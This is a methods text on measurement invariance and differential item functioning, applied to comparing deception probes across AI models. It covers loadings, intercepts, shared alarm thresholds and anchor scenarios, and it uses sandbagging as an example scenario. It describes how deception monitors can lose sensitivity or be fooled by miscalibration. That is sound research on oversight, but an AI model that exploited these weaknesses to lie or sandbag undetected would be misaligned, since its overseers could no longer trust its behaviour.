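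Neutral-text units are usually better for comparing AI models, because the deceptive texts don't affect them. They still depend on which texts count as neutral, because encyclopedia articles and customer chats could give different standard deviations. The researcher should choose the neutral texts, the token positions and the formula before looking at any loadings, and use the same texts for every AI model. Otherwise, as the example shows, the choice of unit can decide the result. Reporting the loadings in the other unit too shows readers how much the result depends on that choice.

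Metric invariance cannot be tested if the researcher rescales every probe so that its average scores on honest and deceptive texts differ by 1. This rescaling makes the loadings nearly equal in any AI model whose factor comes mainly from the difference between the two kinds of text.

### Calibrated concept profiles

Wilam (2026), in *Calibrated concept profiles*, has worked out a detailed procedure for setting units from ordinary text. It measures how individual neurons respond to constructs of the Python programming language, such as the *for* loop, in the model OpenCoder-1.5B. Wilam generates three sets of prompts:

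- Set A contains the construct in its normal role, with names, length and surrounding code drawn at the rates found in a large collection of public Python files.
- Set B contains the same word in another role, for instance *for* inside a comment.
- Set C is ordinary code, generated without regard to any construct.

Set C provides the unit. For each neuron, Wilam takes the mean μ₀ and standard deviation σ₀ of its activation on set C and converts every activation x to

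z = (x − μ₀) ÷ σ₀

The neuron's entry in the profile is its average z on set A minus its average z on set B. An entry of 2 means the neuron's average response to the loop is two of its ordinary standard deviations higher than its average response to the bare word. Because neurons behave differently at different places in a text, Wilam calculates μ₀ and σ₀ separately for 20 kinds of position, defined by the type of token and how far into the prompt it is.

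The choice of unit had a large effect. When Wilam used broader categories of position, the 5% of neurons with the largest entries overlapped with the original 5% by a median of 73% to 87%, depending on how broad the categories were. For many constructs, that was less than the overlap between two independent draws of the prompts. Changing the proportions of the prompt mix also moved the profile, by a median of 2.34 times the distance between two draws.

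Wilam also followed the model through training and found that standardised and raw sizes can move in opposite directions. The standardised response grew for 144 of 169 constructs, while the raw response shrank for 148, because σ₀, the ordinary spread, also shrank. If a raw response falls by 10% and σ₀ by 30%, the standardised response rises by 29%. A developer comparing deception probes across checkpoints in neutral-text units could therefore wrongly conclude that a probe had become more sensitive to deception when the model's activations had only become less variable. Wilam measures size in raw units for this reason, which makes sense for checkpoints of one model but not for comparing LLaMA with Gemma.

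The same procedure would work with a probe's score instead of a neuron's activation. For a deception probe, set A could contain lies, set B could contain honest texts with the same wording, such as a translation of someone else's lie, and set C could contain ordinary conversations. The researcher would compute the standard deviation of the probe's scores on set C, at the same kind of position where the probe is applied to the lies, and draw set C twice to check how stable that standard deviation is.

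We don't yet know whether such units make different AI models comparable, since Wilam studied only one model. Tokenisation may be an obstacle, because models split text differently and a token position in one may not exist in another. Even within OpenCoder, Wilam had to exclude 19 of 188 constructs because the token at the point of measurement varied too much between prompts.

### Why rank correlations cannot test for equal units

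Mechanistic Validity's *F07 — Measurement Invariance* offers a simpler rule for scores that measure how faithfully a circuit, a small part of a network, reproduces the whole network's behaviour on a task. It correctly defines metric invariance as equal loadings, but in practice it tests whether the scores rank circuits in the same order under different conditions. It counts a rank correlation above 0.9 as strong invariance, 0.7 to 0.9 as partial invariance, and anything lower as a violation.

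Like AUROC, a rank correlation depends only on order, so it contains no information about units. A probe whose loading is four times as large in model A as in model B can still rank texts identically in both. The rank correlation is then 1, and under the rule, comparisons between the models would count as valid.

The rule can also reject probes whose loadings are equal. Suppose a probe has a loading of 1 in both AI models, the constructs are identical, the errors are independent, and the constructs and errors all have a variance of 1. Half of the variance in each set of scores is then noise, and the rank correlation is only about 0.5. Mechanistic Validity would treat this as a sign that the scores mean different things, when the probes are actually unreliable. The framework also includes an analysis of differential item functioning, which can detect some differences that rank correlations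 miss, but a high rank correlation by itself is no evidence of equal loadings.

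## Testing for the same zero point (scalar invariance)

A researcher needs equal intercepts as well as equal loadings to compare how deceptive two AI models are on average. If only the loadings are equal, the probe can still return higher scores in one model than in the other at every level of deception.

### Fitting with equal intercepts

The test uses average scores as well as covariances. Once the loadings are equal, probe j's average score in AI model g is

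mean(x_jg) = ν_jg + λ_j · κ_g

where κ (kappa) is the average level of the construct. In the metric model, each probe has its own intercept in each AI model. Eight intercepts reproduce eight average scores exactly, whatever κ is, so the researcher simply sets κ to zero in both AI models. The scalar model has only four intercepts, which the AI models share. It keeps κ at zero in model A and estimates it in model B. That makes five parameters for eight averages, so the degrees of freedom rise from 7 to 10, or from 18 to 21 in a paired analysis. The researcher again checks how much worse the stricter model fits.

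If the model still fits, researchers may compare construct means across groups, as Leitgöb and colleagues explain. This applies to continuous scores. Tse, Lai and Zhang (2023) show in *Does strict invariance matter?* that with yes/no items, even a correctly specified scalar model does not permit the comparison. Researchers should therefore analyse the probe scores themselves, not a record of which texts the probe flagged.

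Intercepts depend on where the researcher puts the zero, just as loadings depend on the unit. If the researcher subtracts each probe's average over the test texts, separately in each AI model, all eight averages become zero. The scalar model then fits perfectly and the estimated difference in deception is zero, however much the AI models actually differ. Subtracting each probe's average over neutral text instead avoids this, because the test texts no longer determine the zero.

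### A worked example

Suppose four probes have loadings of 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.6 in both AI models. In model B, the average level of deception is 0.2 higher and the role-play probe's intercept is 0.5 higher.

| Probe | Loading | Gap due to deception (0.2 × loading) | Gap due to intercept | Total gap, B minus A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0 | 0.18 |
| Instructed lies | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.16 |
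| Role-played lies | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.5 | 0.66 |
| Concealed trading | 0.6 | 0.12 | 0 | 0.12 |
| Average | 0.775 | 0.155 | 0.125 | 0.28 |

Averaging the four probes gives a gap of 0.28, of which 0.125, or 45%, is unrelated to the level of deception. Dividing that gap by the average loading puts the difference on the construct at 0.36, but the real difference is 0.2.

The scalar test would detect this. If the construct and the scores have a variance of 1 and each AI model contributes 500 texts as an independent group, chi-square rises by about 130, whereas the expected rise with equal intercepts is 3. CFI falls by about 0.07, which exceeds the customary limit of 0.01. But a shift of up to about 0.19 in the role-play probe would stay within that limit. A shift of 0.19 would add almost a third to the part of the gap that comes from deception.

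### Sharing an alarm threshold

Intercepts matter most when you use one threshold for several AI models. If a probe's scores on honest texts in model A are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a threshold of 1.645 wrongly flags 5% of those texts. If the same probe's scores on honest texts in model B are 0.5 higher, that threshold is only 1.145 standard deviations above their mean and wrongly flags 12.6%.

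If the shift affects deceptive texts too, AUROC does not change. With deceptive scores averaging 2 in A and 2.5 in B, AUROC is 0.921 in each model. But the shared threshold catches 64% of the deceptive texts in A and 80% in B, so the alarm is more sensitive in B than anyone chose. Pooling the scores from both models barely reveals the problem, because AUROC only falls to 0.915. Shire and Kim found threshold failures between versions of the same model, so the concern is not only theoretical.

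A shared threshold requires more than scalar invariance. If the honest scores in B had the same mean as in A but a standard deviation of 1.2, the false-alarm rate would be 8.5%. Psychologists use the term strict invariance when error variances are equal as well as loadings and intercepts. Leitgöb and colleagues note that most applied studies skip this level because it does not affect comparisons of construct means. However, unequal error variances can change decisions about individual cases, in hiring tests as well as in monitoring. *Understanding the Impact of Partial Factorial Invariance on Selection Accuracy* (2017) provides an R script for examining how selection decisions get worse when only some test items work the same way in all groups.

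### Shifts that look like real differences

The test can't detect every change in intercepts. Suppose that each intercept in model B is higher by c times the probe's loading. The average score is then

ν_j + c · λ_j + λ_j · κ_B = ν_j + λ_j · (κ_B + c)

The scalar model fits perfectly and estimates the construct mean as κ_B + c. Intercept shifts of 0.18, 0.16, 0.16 and 0.12 therefore produce exactly the same averages as a real difference in deception of 0.2. Neither more texts nor a stricter cut-off would distinguish the two.

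A shift that is the same size for every probe is almost as hard to detect as one exactly proportional to the loadings. If every intercept in the example were 0.2 higher in B and the two AI models were equally deceptive, the scalar model would give an estimated difference of 0.24 between them. With 500 texts per AI model, the misfit would add less than 2 to chi-square.

Such shifts can easily arise with probes, because logistic regression builds the proportion of deceptive training texts into the probe's constant. Suppose a researcher labels the same training prompts separately for each AI model, and 30% are labeled deceptive for A and 60% for B. The log-odds of those proportions are −0.85 and 0.41, so B's probe scores are about 1.25 higher for the same evidence. If the researcher trains all four probes this way, they all shift together. Giving deceptive and honest texts equal total weight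 in training removes this cause.

*GYROval*, a benchmark of cultural values, has a similar weakness. Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 language models choose between two defensible actions and counted how often each model chose the option at a given pole, such as the more secular one. That option came second in 129 of the 141 items where they could identify it from its wording. The main run kept the order fixed, so a model that tends to pick the second option would score higher on nearly every item. They acknowledge that this preference would add a constant offset to each model's score. A pilot study found no substantial order effects, but no record of the pilot's size survives.

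The models' ranking stayed the same when Didenko and colleagues changed the role, topic, language or sampling temperature, even though absolute scores moved by more than 20% of the scale. This is evidence that the ranking doesn't depend on those choices, but it doesn't rule out the offset, because a constant preference for the second option would also produce a stable ranking.

If the concept depends only on the text, the researcher can fix κ at the same value in both AI models, as with the construct's variance in the metric test. Fixing κ raises the degrees of freedom to 11 and makes a shared shift testable, but again it doesn't work for lies.

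### Models that say "no" more readily

Huang, Lu and Cai (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Yes*, observed a close parallel to intercept shifts in what models write. They asked eight models in six languages for moral judgments on up to 105 short stories. Each question came in two opposite wordings, such as "Was what Finn did wrong?" and the same question with "right". Let q_w be the share of clear answers that call the act wrong when the question says "wrong", and q_r the share that call it wrong when the question says "right". Then

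judgment = (q_w + q_r) ÷ 2

answer habit = (q_w − q_r) ÷ 2

A tendency to say "no" lowers q_w and raises q_r. If the two changes are equal in size, they cancel out in the judgment, and the tendency appears only in the habit, as a negative number.

When the models had to begin with yes or no, they were biased towards "no" in all 48 combinations of model and language, with an average bias of −0.11. With this bias, a model with a judgment of 0.60 would call the act wrong 49% of the time when "yes" meant wrong and 71% of the time when "no" did. The interaction between model and language accounted for 56% of the variance in the bias, so a single correction for each model, or for each language, would leave much of the bias in place.

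A benchmark with only one wording could therefore rank models by their habits. For example, two models could both have a judgment of 0.60 but have habits of −0.02 and −0.20. They would score 0.58 and 0.40 when asked whether acts are wrong, making the first model seem more severe, but 0.62 and 0.80 when asked whether acts are right, making the second seem more severe.

The judgments themselves were much more stable. For plain questions, story-by-story judgments had median correlations of at least 0.90 across the different ways of asking and of reading the answers. When the same model answered in two languages, its judgment of a story differed by an average of 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.15 for two different models in the same language.

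Negative questions caused a more serious failure. After "Do you not agree with what X did?", a "yes" can mean that the model agrees or that it does not. The first word contradicted the rest of the sentence in 31.3% of replies, compared with 3.3% for plain questions. If "yes" stands for opposite judgments in two models, the loading has opposite signs in the two models, and correcting the intercept cannot fix that.

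Huang and colleagues studied answers rather than activations, and they caution that their two quantities do not fully separate judgment from bias. Their design would still help with probes. If most lies in the training texts are denials, a deception probe may respond partly to the word "no", and an AI model that says "no" more often will get a higher average score. Pairing every question with its reverse, so that half the lies begin with "yes", would reduce this effect.

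### Letting some intercepts differ

If the scalar model fails, the researcher can let some intercepts differ between AI models and keep the rest equal. Byrne and colleagues proposed this approach, called partial invariance, in 1989. In the worked example, freeing the role-play probe's intercept restores the fit with 9 degrees of freedom and gives the correct difference of 0.2. The convention of keeping at least two indicators equal applies to intercepts too. Leitgöb and colleagues report that a few studies found partial invariance insufficient for comparing means, but more recent simulations found it sufficient under various conditions.

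It is hard to know which intercepts to free. Dividing each probe's gap by its loading gives 0.2, 0.2, 0.825 and 0.2, so the role-play probe stands out, but only because the other three agree. If the trading probe's gap were 0.495 instead of 0.12, the four values would be 0.2, 0.2, 0.825 and 0.825. The researcher could free the intercepts of the last two probes and conclude that the models differ by 0.2, or free those of the first two and conclude that they differ by 0.825. Both versions fit perfectly, so the estimated difference depends on the choice of anchor items, the ones assumed to work alike. *A Causal Framework for the Comparability of Latent Variables* (2024) warns that a wrong choice can bias the comparison.

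### Alignment for many models

With 20 AI models and four probes, there are 80 intercepts, and freeing them one at a time is slow and somewhat subjective. In 2014, Asparouhov and Muthén introduced an automatic alternative called alignment. It starts from the configural model, then chooses each group's construct mean and variance to make as many loadings and intercepts as possible nearly equal across groups.

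Alignment does this by minimising a total penalty for the remaining differences. In the usual version, the penalty for each difference is roughly the square root of its size, which favours one large difference over several small ones. In the worked example, if the models are assumed to differ by 0.2 in deception, only one intercept differs, by 0.5, and the penalty is √0.5, or 0.71. Assuming a difference of 0.36 spreads the mismatch over all four probes and raises the penalty to about 1.65. Alignment therefore gives 0.2, whereas minimising squared differences would give 0.36.

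Leitgöb and colleagues give a rule of thumb that alignment works if fewer than 20% of the loadings and intercepts differ, although it can also work when half of them do. Its success depends on whether the true pattern of differences is also the simplest one, because alignment will choose a simpler pattern if it fits the data equally well. Alignment always fits exactly as well as the configural model, so good fit is no evidence that the resulting ranking is right.

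Alignment is riskier in AI studies for two reasons. First, the groups may fall into families, and alignment tends to treat the largest family as the standard. If 12 of the 20 models were fine-tunes of the same Qwen model, alignment would probably treat their shared intercepts as normal and the other eight models' intercepts as deviations. Second, the original method assumes independent groups, so it doesn't suit paired scores, although Leitgöb and colleagues describe a planned extension to repeated measurements.

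### Recalibrating on honest texts

Researchers can give probes in different AI models a common zero, which questionnaires rarely allow. They can collect texts that contain no deception, but they can't find respondents whose attitude toward immigration is known to be exactly zero. The construct is zero on these texts, so a deception probe's average score on them is its intercept. Subtracting that average from the probe's scores in each model sets the common zero. It also removes shifts proportional to the loadings, which the scalar test misses.

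If the probe is used as an alarm, the researcher can reset its threshold using honest texts, as Shire and Kim did with harmless prompts. In the earlier example, aiming for a 5% false-alarm rate would raise B's threshold from 1.645 to 2.145. More honest texts make the new threshold more precise. With 200, the true false-alarm rate will usually fall between 2% and 8%.

Recalibration works only if the texts used to set the threshold are honest. Suppose a developer recalibrates on B's ordinary traffic without knowing that 10% of it is lies, which score 2 standard deviations above the honest average. A threshold that flags 5% of this traffic is too high. It catches 39% of the lies, compared with 64% for a threshold set on honest texts alone. The more often a model lies, the higher this threshold becomes and the smaller the share of lies it catches. Because the threshold is set to flag 5% of traffic,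 the developer would also see the same alarm rate for an honest model and a deceptive one.

The kind of honest text used to set the zero point also matters. If B's role-play probe reacts to theatrical language, its scores may be normal on business letters and too high on honest fiction. A zero point set on the letters would then be wrong for fiction.

### Does a failed test rule out comparison?

Most researchers who compare groups don't run the test. *A Causal Framework for the Comparability of Latent Variables* cites a review of 918 comparisons of construct means in two journals. Only 40 of those comparisons mentioned invariance. Cross-cultural researchers disagree about whether this omission is serious.

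Christian Welzel, a political scientist who studies values across countries, has long argued against treating the "internal coherence" of a set of items as the main standard of quality. In a reply that Rudnev published in *Christian Welzel addresses my criticism* (2016), he says that a measure may fail that standard and still correlate strongly with the things it should predict. Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2021) add in *Non-Invariance?* that invariance tests often fail for arithmetic reasons. On a scale with a fixed top and bottom, a group whose average is close to one end has less room to vary, so its items relate to one another differently even if everyone understands the questions in the same way.

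The arithmetic argument applies to a linear probe if the researcher converts its log-odds into probabilities, but not if they analyse the raw scores, which have no upper or lower limit. Raising the log-odds from 0 to 1 raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.73, but raising the log-odds from 3 to 4 raises the probability only from 0.95 to 0.98. An AI model with generally high scores would therefore seem to have smaller loadings, although its probe works in the same way. Ratings from 1 to 10 by an AI judge have the same weakness. A failed test on bounded scores is weak evidence that the construct differs, and the researcher should repeat it on unbounded scores if possible.

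The argument from correlations with outside variables is less convincing. In *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, Meuleman and colleagues (2022) reply that checking a measure against related variables already assumes that it is comparable across groups. Another reply, *Evidence of Validity Does Not Rule Out Systematic Bias*, agrees that mechanical use of factor analysis can mislead, but uses simulations and survey data to show that a biased measure can still have the expected correlations. Welzel and colleagues respond to both in *Against the Mainstream*, arguing that the arithmetic of scales with fixed endpoints makes the standard tests inconclusive.

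Probes show why Welzel's critics are right about intercepts. A high AUROC against verified lies is the kind of outside link that Welzel values, but it can't show whether B's average is comparable with A's, because adding a constant to all of B's scores doesn't change its AUROC. A better check would correlate the average scores of many AI models with how often each one lies. Even that requires a lie count that works equally well in every model, so Meuleman and colleagues' objection still applies.

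Some psychometricians reject the need for invariance on other grounds. They argue that unequal intercepts only mean that the difference between groups varies from item to item, and that the average of these differences is still valid. If a researcher defines deceptiveness as the mean of these four probe scores, then model B is 0.28 higher and there is nothing to correct. Partial invariance and alignment give 0.2 because they treat the role-play probe as an outlier. The data can't confirm that assumption, and it may be wrong. B might lie more when it plays a role, and the correction would then discard part of what the researcher wanted to measure.

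This argument shows that the choice between 0.2 and 0.28 can't rest on statistics alone. But it is weaker for probes than for established questionnaires. A widely used attitude scale has a fixed set of items, and people care about the total. There is no such standard set of four deception probes, and another research team might reasonably leave out the role-play probe and find a gap of 0.15. Because the result depends so much on the choice of probes, it is weak evidence about deception in general.

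Some evidence also suggests that the choice of method often matters little in practice. Bratt, in *Benefits of a Pragmatic Approach*, compared social and political trust in 39 countries, using data from 546,954 respondents. Simple averages of the items gave almost the same results for countries as factor scores that allowed for approximate invariance. Researchers who rank AI models can make the same comparison with little effort, and a ranking that changes with the method deserves little trust. Agreement between the methods is only modest support for a ranking, since both would miss a shift that affects all the probes.

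*A Causal Framework for the Comparability of Latent Variables* takes a more useful approach by looking for the cause of the failure. It argues against using invariance as a "gateway test" that only permits or forbids further analysis, because the result doesn't explain why the groups differ. Instead, the researcher draws a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects. Invariance fails when the group affects an item through a path that bypasses the construct.

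Suppose the role-play probe's score rises by 0.005 for each extra token, and model B's replies are 100 tokens longer than A's. The difference in length would then explain the whole intercept shift of 0.5. The researcher could test this by adding length to the measurement model or by comparing replies of equal length. If the shift disappears, 0.2 is the better estimate of the difference in deception.

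The diagram also shows when adjusting for length would be a mistake. If B's replies are longer because deceptive replies take more words, length is on the path from deception to the score, and holding it constant would remove part of deception's effect. The researcher can check this by comparing the lengths of B's honest and deceptive replies to similar prompts. The adjustment is reasonable if B's honest replies are also 100 tokens longer than A's and its deceptive replies are no longer than its honest ones.

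## Finding scenarios that work differently in different models (DIF analysis)

Tests of loadings and intercepts can show that a probe responds differently in two AI models, but not which scenarios are responsible. Differential item functioning (DIF) analysis can identify those scenarios by comparing variants of the two models that have the same overall score and finding where the probe still responds differently.

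Similar totals can hide such differences. *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) describes two models, OpenBuddy and Smaug, whose totals on a reasoning benchmark differ by only seven correct answers out of 5,761, although one is better at putting adjectives in the right order and the other at logical deduction. Two models could likewise have the same average deception score even though a probe flags one more often in negotiations and the other more often in safety tests.

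### Variants in place of people

Test developers use DIF analysis to find exam questions that are harder for one group than for another, even among people of equal ability. The variant design replaces the people with variants of each AI model and the questions with scenarios. A researcher might run 300 system-prompt variants of each model through 40 scenarios and record whether a refitted deception probe scores each reply above a threshold.

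Variants of one model are weak stand-ins for independent people because they share most or all of their weights. In *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026) gave seven psychological questionnaires to nine language models, five times each in Chinese and in English. Answers varied so much less between runs of the same model than between different models that they were enough to identify the model. System prompts that ask for different behaviour should create more variety than repeated runs do, but 300 variants will still carry less information than 300 unrelated people. Even with people, DIF analysis needs at least hundreds of test-takers per group, according to *Finding Words Associated with DIF* (Maeda and Lu, 2025).

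The two models' variants also have to cover the same range of scores. If nearly all of model A's variants score higher than all of model B's, there are almost no variants with similar scores to match.

### The Mantel-Haenszel procedure

Sandbagging means deliberately underperforming on a test, for example to hide a dangerous ability. Suppose one of the 40 scenarios gives the model a reason to sandbag, and the researcher wants to know whether the probe works alike on it in models A and B. The Mantel-Haenszel procedure takes four steps:

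1. For each variant, count how many of the other 39 scenarios the probe flags.
2. Sort the variants of both models into strata by this count, using the same limits for both. In this example there are three strata, each with 100 variants of each model.
3. In each stratum, count how many variants of each model the probe flags in the sandbagging scenario.
4. Combine the strata into one odds ratio.

| Score on the other scenarios | A: flagged | A: not flagged | B: flagged | B: not flagged | Odds ratio |
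|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10 | 90 | 5 | 95 | 2.11 |
| Middle | 50 | 50 | 30 | 70 | 2.33 |
| High | 90 | 10 | 80 | 20 | 2.25 |

The common odds ratio is

Σ (A flagged × B not flagged ÷ N) ÷ Σ (A not flagged × B flagged ÷ N)

where N is the number of variants in the stratum, here 200. This gives (4.75 + 17.5 + 9) ÷ (2.25 + 7.5 + 4) = 2.27. Among variants with similar scores on the other scenarios, the odds of a flag are therefore about 2.3 times as high in A as in B.

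The testing industry usually converts this ratio to an index, −2.35 × ln(odds ratio), which is −1.93 here. The minus sign means that the probe flags the scenario more readily in A, the reference group. Under the customary size classes given by Maeda and Lu, DIF is negligible if the index is below 1 in absolute value or does not differ significantly from zero. It is large if the absolute value is at least 1.5 and significantly greater than 1, and intermediate otherwise.

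With an index of −1.93, the scenario is in the "large" range if the index's absolute value is also significantly greater than 1. The standard error is about 0.52, so 1.93 is 1.78 standard errors above 1, and a one-sided test at the 5% level requires 1.645. The scenario just qualifies, provided the variants are independent. If each model's 300 variants are instead 30 system prompts in 10 paraphrases each, and results for paraphrases of the same prompt correlate at 0.1 within a stratum, the variance grows by a factor of roughly 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9 and the standard error rises to 0.72. The scenario then fails the test and drops to "intermediate". Researchers can allow for this correlation by resampling whole prompts, with all their paraphrases, when they estimate the standard error.

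Matching matters because one model may be more deceptive overall. Suppose another scenario works identically in both models, and the probe flags 10%, 50% and 90% of its variants in the three strata. If A has 50, 100 and 150 variants in these strata and B has 150, 100 and 50, the probe flags 63% of A's variants and 37% of B's. The common odds ratio is still 1, which correctly indicates no DIF.

Three strata are rather coarse, though. If A is more deceptive overall, its variants will tend to be more deceptive than B's even within a stratum, which can make an ordinary scenario appear to have DIF. Narrower strata reduce this error but contain fewer variants. In *Gender Fairness within the Force Concept Inventory* (2017), a study of a physics test, dividing students into five groups by score left only a few women in the top group, and the results depended strongly on the number of groups.

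### Logistic regression and item response models

The Mantel-Haenszel procedure assumes that the odds ratio is about the same at every level. Logistic regression can check this assumption. For one scenario, the researcher fits

log-odds of a flag = β₀ + β₁ · s + β₂ · g + β₃ · g · s

where s is the variant's score on the other scenarios and g is 1 for variants of A and 0 for variants of B. If β₂ differs from zero and β₃ does not, the probe flags the scenario more (or less) readily in A by the same log-odds at every score. Psychometricians call this uniform DIF. If β₃ differs from zero, the gap between the models changes with the score, which is non-uniform DIF. Researchers can test both terms with a likelihood ratio test or a Wald test, as *Enhancing Psychometric Analysis with Interactive SIA Modules* (2024) explains.

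The sandbagging scenario has uniform DIF because the log-odds differ by similar amounts in the three strata (0.75, 0.85 and 0.81). DIF would be non-uniform if, out of every 100 variants in each stratum, the probe flagged 10, 50 and 90 in A but 30, 50 and 70 in B. The odds ratios would then be 0.26, 1 and 3.86. The Mantel-Haenszel procedure would combine them into exactly 1 and miss the difference, while logistic regression would give a β₃ of 1.35 per stratum. In this scenario, the probe separates deceptive from honest variants much better in A than in B.

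A yes-or-no flag discards information, and the result can depend on the threshold. Researchers who have the raw probe scores can use ordinary linear regression with the same four terms.

Wallin and Huang (2026) point out in *Differential Item Functioning*, a review of the field, that matching on an observed score is generally not the same as matching on the construct. The score s has this weakness because it is a count of flags over 39 scenarios, which is partly noise. If A is more deceptive on average, a variant of A is probably somewhat more deceptive than a variant of B with the same count.

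Item response theory deals with this by estimating each variant's level of the construct, θ (theta), together with the properties of each scenario:

log-odds of a flag = (a + γ · g) · θ + d + δ · g

The parameter a measures how strongly flags in this scenario depend on the construct, and d is the log-odds of a flag when θ is zero. They correspond to the loading and intercept in factor analysis. The log-odds for the two models differ by δ + γθ, so δ (delta) represents uniform DIF and γ (gamma) represents non-uniform DIF.

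The drawbacks of item response models are that they estimate more parameters and assume that θ is the only reason flags in different scenarios are correlated. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) explains that this assumption can fail even for language models with no memory between questions, because two questions may depend on another shared factor. For example, two fictional scenarios might both depend on how a variant responds to fiction.

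### Anchor scenarios and circularity

All three methods need some scenarios that work alike in both models. *Item Response Theory* (2021) notes that the Mantel-Haenszel procedure implicitly assumes this of every scenario except the one being tested. In an item response analysis, the researcher normally specifies which scenarios work alike, called anchor items, and sets their γ and δ to zero.

A bad anchor distorts the results for everything else. Wallin and Huang illustrate this with five items, two of which have uniform DIF.

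| Item | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIF on the intended scale (log-odds) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| DIF with item 5 as the anchor | −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.2 | 0 |

If the researcher wrongly treats item 5 as an anchor, the analysis counts its DIF of 0.8 as a real difference between the groups. The estimated group difference then rises by 0.8, and the three items without DIF appear to have DIF in the opposite direction. This analysis fits the responses as well as the correct one does.

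Researchers often try to avoid bad anchors by purification. They start with all the items, remove those that show DIF, recompute the matching score from the rest, and repeat until the set stops changing. But each round relies on the anchors from the previous one, and Wallin and Huang warn that the final set may still contain bad anchors.

A better choice of procedure would not fully solve this problem. Bechger and Maris (2015) argue in *A Statistical Test for Differential Item Pair Functioning* that in the simplest item response model, where a is the same for every item, the data only determine how difficult items are relative to one another. In the table, items 4 and 5 differ by 0.2 and items 1 and 5 differ by 0.8 in either row, but the position of any single item depends on the anchor. So a test that compares a scenario with an anchor can show that their relative difficulty differs between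 the models, but not which of the two is responsible.

Bechger and Maris show the consequences using answers to six test items from 2,768 Dutch trainee teachers, grouped by whether they had come from vocational or secondary education. Three standard methods all flagged the same four items as having DIF. After two of those items were removed, the same methods no longer flagged the other two, but they did flag an item they had not flagged before.

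As with freed intercepts, the choice of anchor can change the comparison between groups. *A Different View on DIF* (Bechger, Maris and Verstralen, 2010) describes an invented arithmetic test on which the relative difficulty of some items differs between primary and secondary pupils. One analysis anchors the test on the two items that keep their relative difficulty, and the other anchors it on a subtraction problem that both groups should find easy. The two analyses fit equally well, but with the same pass mark, half of the second group passes under one and about 10% under the other.

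Instead of using anchors, some methods assume that most items work alike, much as alignment does. One chooses the scale that minimizes the sum of the absolute DIF effects. In the five-item example, this scale sets the median effect to zero and recovers the first row. Strobl, Kopf and colleagues (2021), in *Anchor Point Selection*, use the Gini index, a measure of income inequality, to align the scales without first choosing anchor items. But Bechger and Maris point out that the data can't confirm the assumption, and that items in the minority in one test may be in the majority in another. If 25 of 40 scenarios are fictional and the probe reacts to fiction in model A, such a method would treat the fictional scenarios as normal and flag the 15 realistic ones.

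It is therefore better to choose anchor scenarios using evidence from outside the analysis, before looking at the results. Simple factual lies are good candidates if the researcher has verified them in both models. The researcher should repeat the analysis with other reasonable anchors and report which scenarios it flags every time. The researcher could also test every pair of scenarios and report which groups keep their relative positions, without claiming to know which group has moved.

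### Testing many scenarios

With 40 scenarios and a 5% significance level, an analysis will flag two scenarios on average even if none has DIF. The simplest fix, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests. The sandbagging scenario has a p-value of about 0.0003 if the variants are independent, so it is still flagged at the corrected level of 0.05 ÷ 40 = 0.00125. With 400 scenarios, the corrected level would be 0.000125 and the scenario would not be flagged.

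The Benjamini-Hochberg correction is less strict. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05 × 1/40, the second with 0.05 × 2/40, and so on. It then flags every scenario up to the last one that passes. This limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged scenarios to 5%, whereas Bonferroni limits the chance of any false alarm. Benjamini-Hochberg is reasonable for selecting scenarios to examine further, and Bonferroni is safer for a claim about a particular scenario.

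A third approach uses simulation to set the cut-off. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) used it in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, which is probably the closest published study to a DIF analysis of safety probes, although it analysed the models' answers rather than probe readings. They compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models on HarmBench, a set of requests that a safe model should refuse. They sorted the models into three bands by estimated tendency to refuse and applied the Mantel-Haenszel procedure to each request. They also simulated 5,000 datasets without DIF, recorded the largest result in each, and set the cut-off so that only 5% of those results exceeded it. Testing each request on its own flagged 94 of the 398 requests, compared with about 20 expected by chance. Only 13 were still flagged under the stricter, simulated cut-off.

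Even 13 flags may be too many. Stewart and colleagues caution that models from one developer share training pipelines, so they are not independent test-takers, and this may inflate the number of flags. Variants of a single model are even more closely related.

Even with such a correction, a test on a very large sample can flag trivial differences, which is why the size classes matter. But the classes are conventions too. *Refining Effect-Size Measures and Classification for Differential Item Functioning* (2026) warns against outdated cut-offs and notes that different detection methods can disagree about which items have DIF. The same index can also represent gaps of different sizes at different levels. In the sandbagging example, an index of −1.93 corresponds to a gap of 20 percentage points in the middle stratum but only 5 in the lowest.

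### When the flagged scenarios have something in common

A flagged scenario is more informative if others like it are flagged too. Suppose 10 of the 40 scenarios are fictional, and all five flagged scenarios are among those 10. If the flags fell at random, this would happen about one time in 2,600. The calculation counts as evidence only if the researcher listed fiction as a possible cause beforehand, because almost any five scenarios have something in common. Otherwise, the researcher should write new fictional scenarios and test those.

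The researcher can also test all 10 fictional scenarios together. SIBTEST, another standard DIF method, compares the groups' total scores on a bundle of items after matching on the remaining items. It can detect a shift that affects every fictional scenario but is too small to show up in any one of them.

A cluster often means that the scenarios also measure a second construct. HarmBench, for example, contains direct requests, requests within a longer context, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text. When Stewart and colleagues matched models separately on each type, the number of flags fell from 13 to one. They think reproducing copyrighted text depends mostly on what a model has memorised, so two models with the same total may have reached it differently. However, they calculated the separate scores from the same requests they were testing, so matching on those scores could have hidden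 a real difference between the developers. The drop in flags therefore doesn't show that the developers' models behave alike within each type.

For a cluster of fictional scenarios, there are at least three explanations to check:

- The probe may react to fictional language more strongly in A than in B. In that case, it should also give higher scores to honest fiction in A.
- A's variants may really lie more often in fiction. Separate lie labels for each model, based on what its variants believe, would show this.
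- A may treat the scenarios as real while B writes fiction, in which case the two models are not facing the same test.

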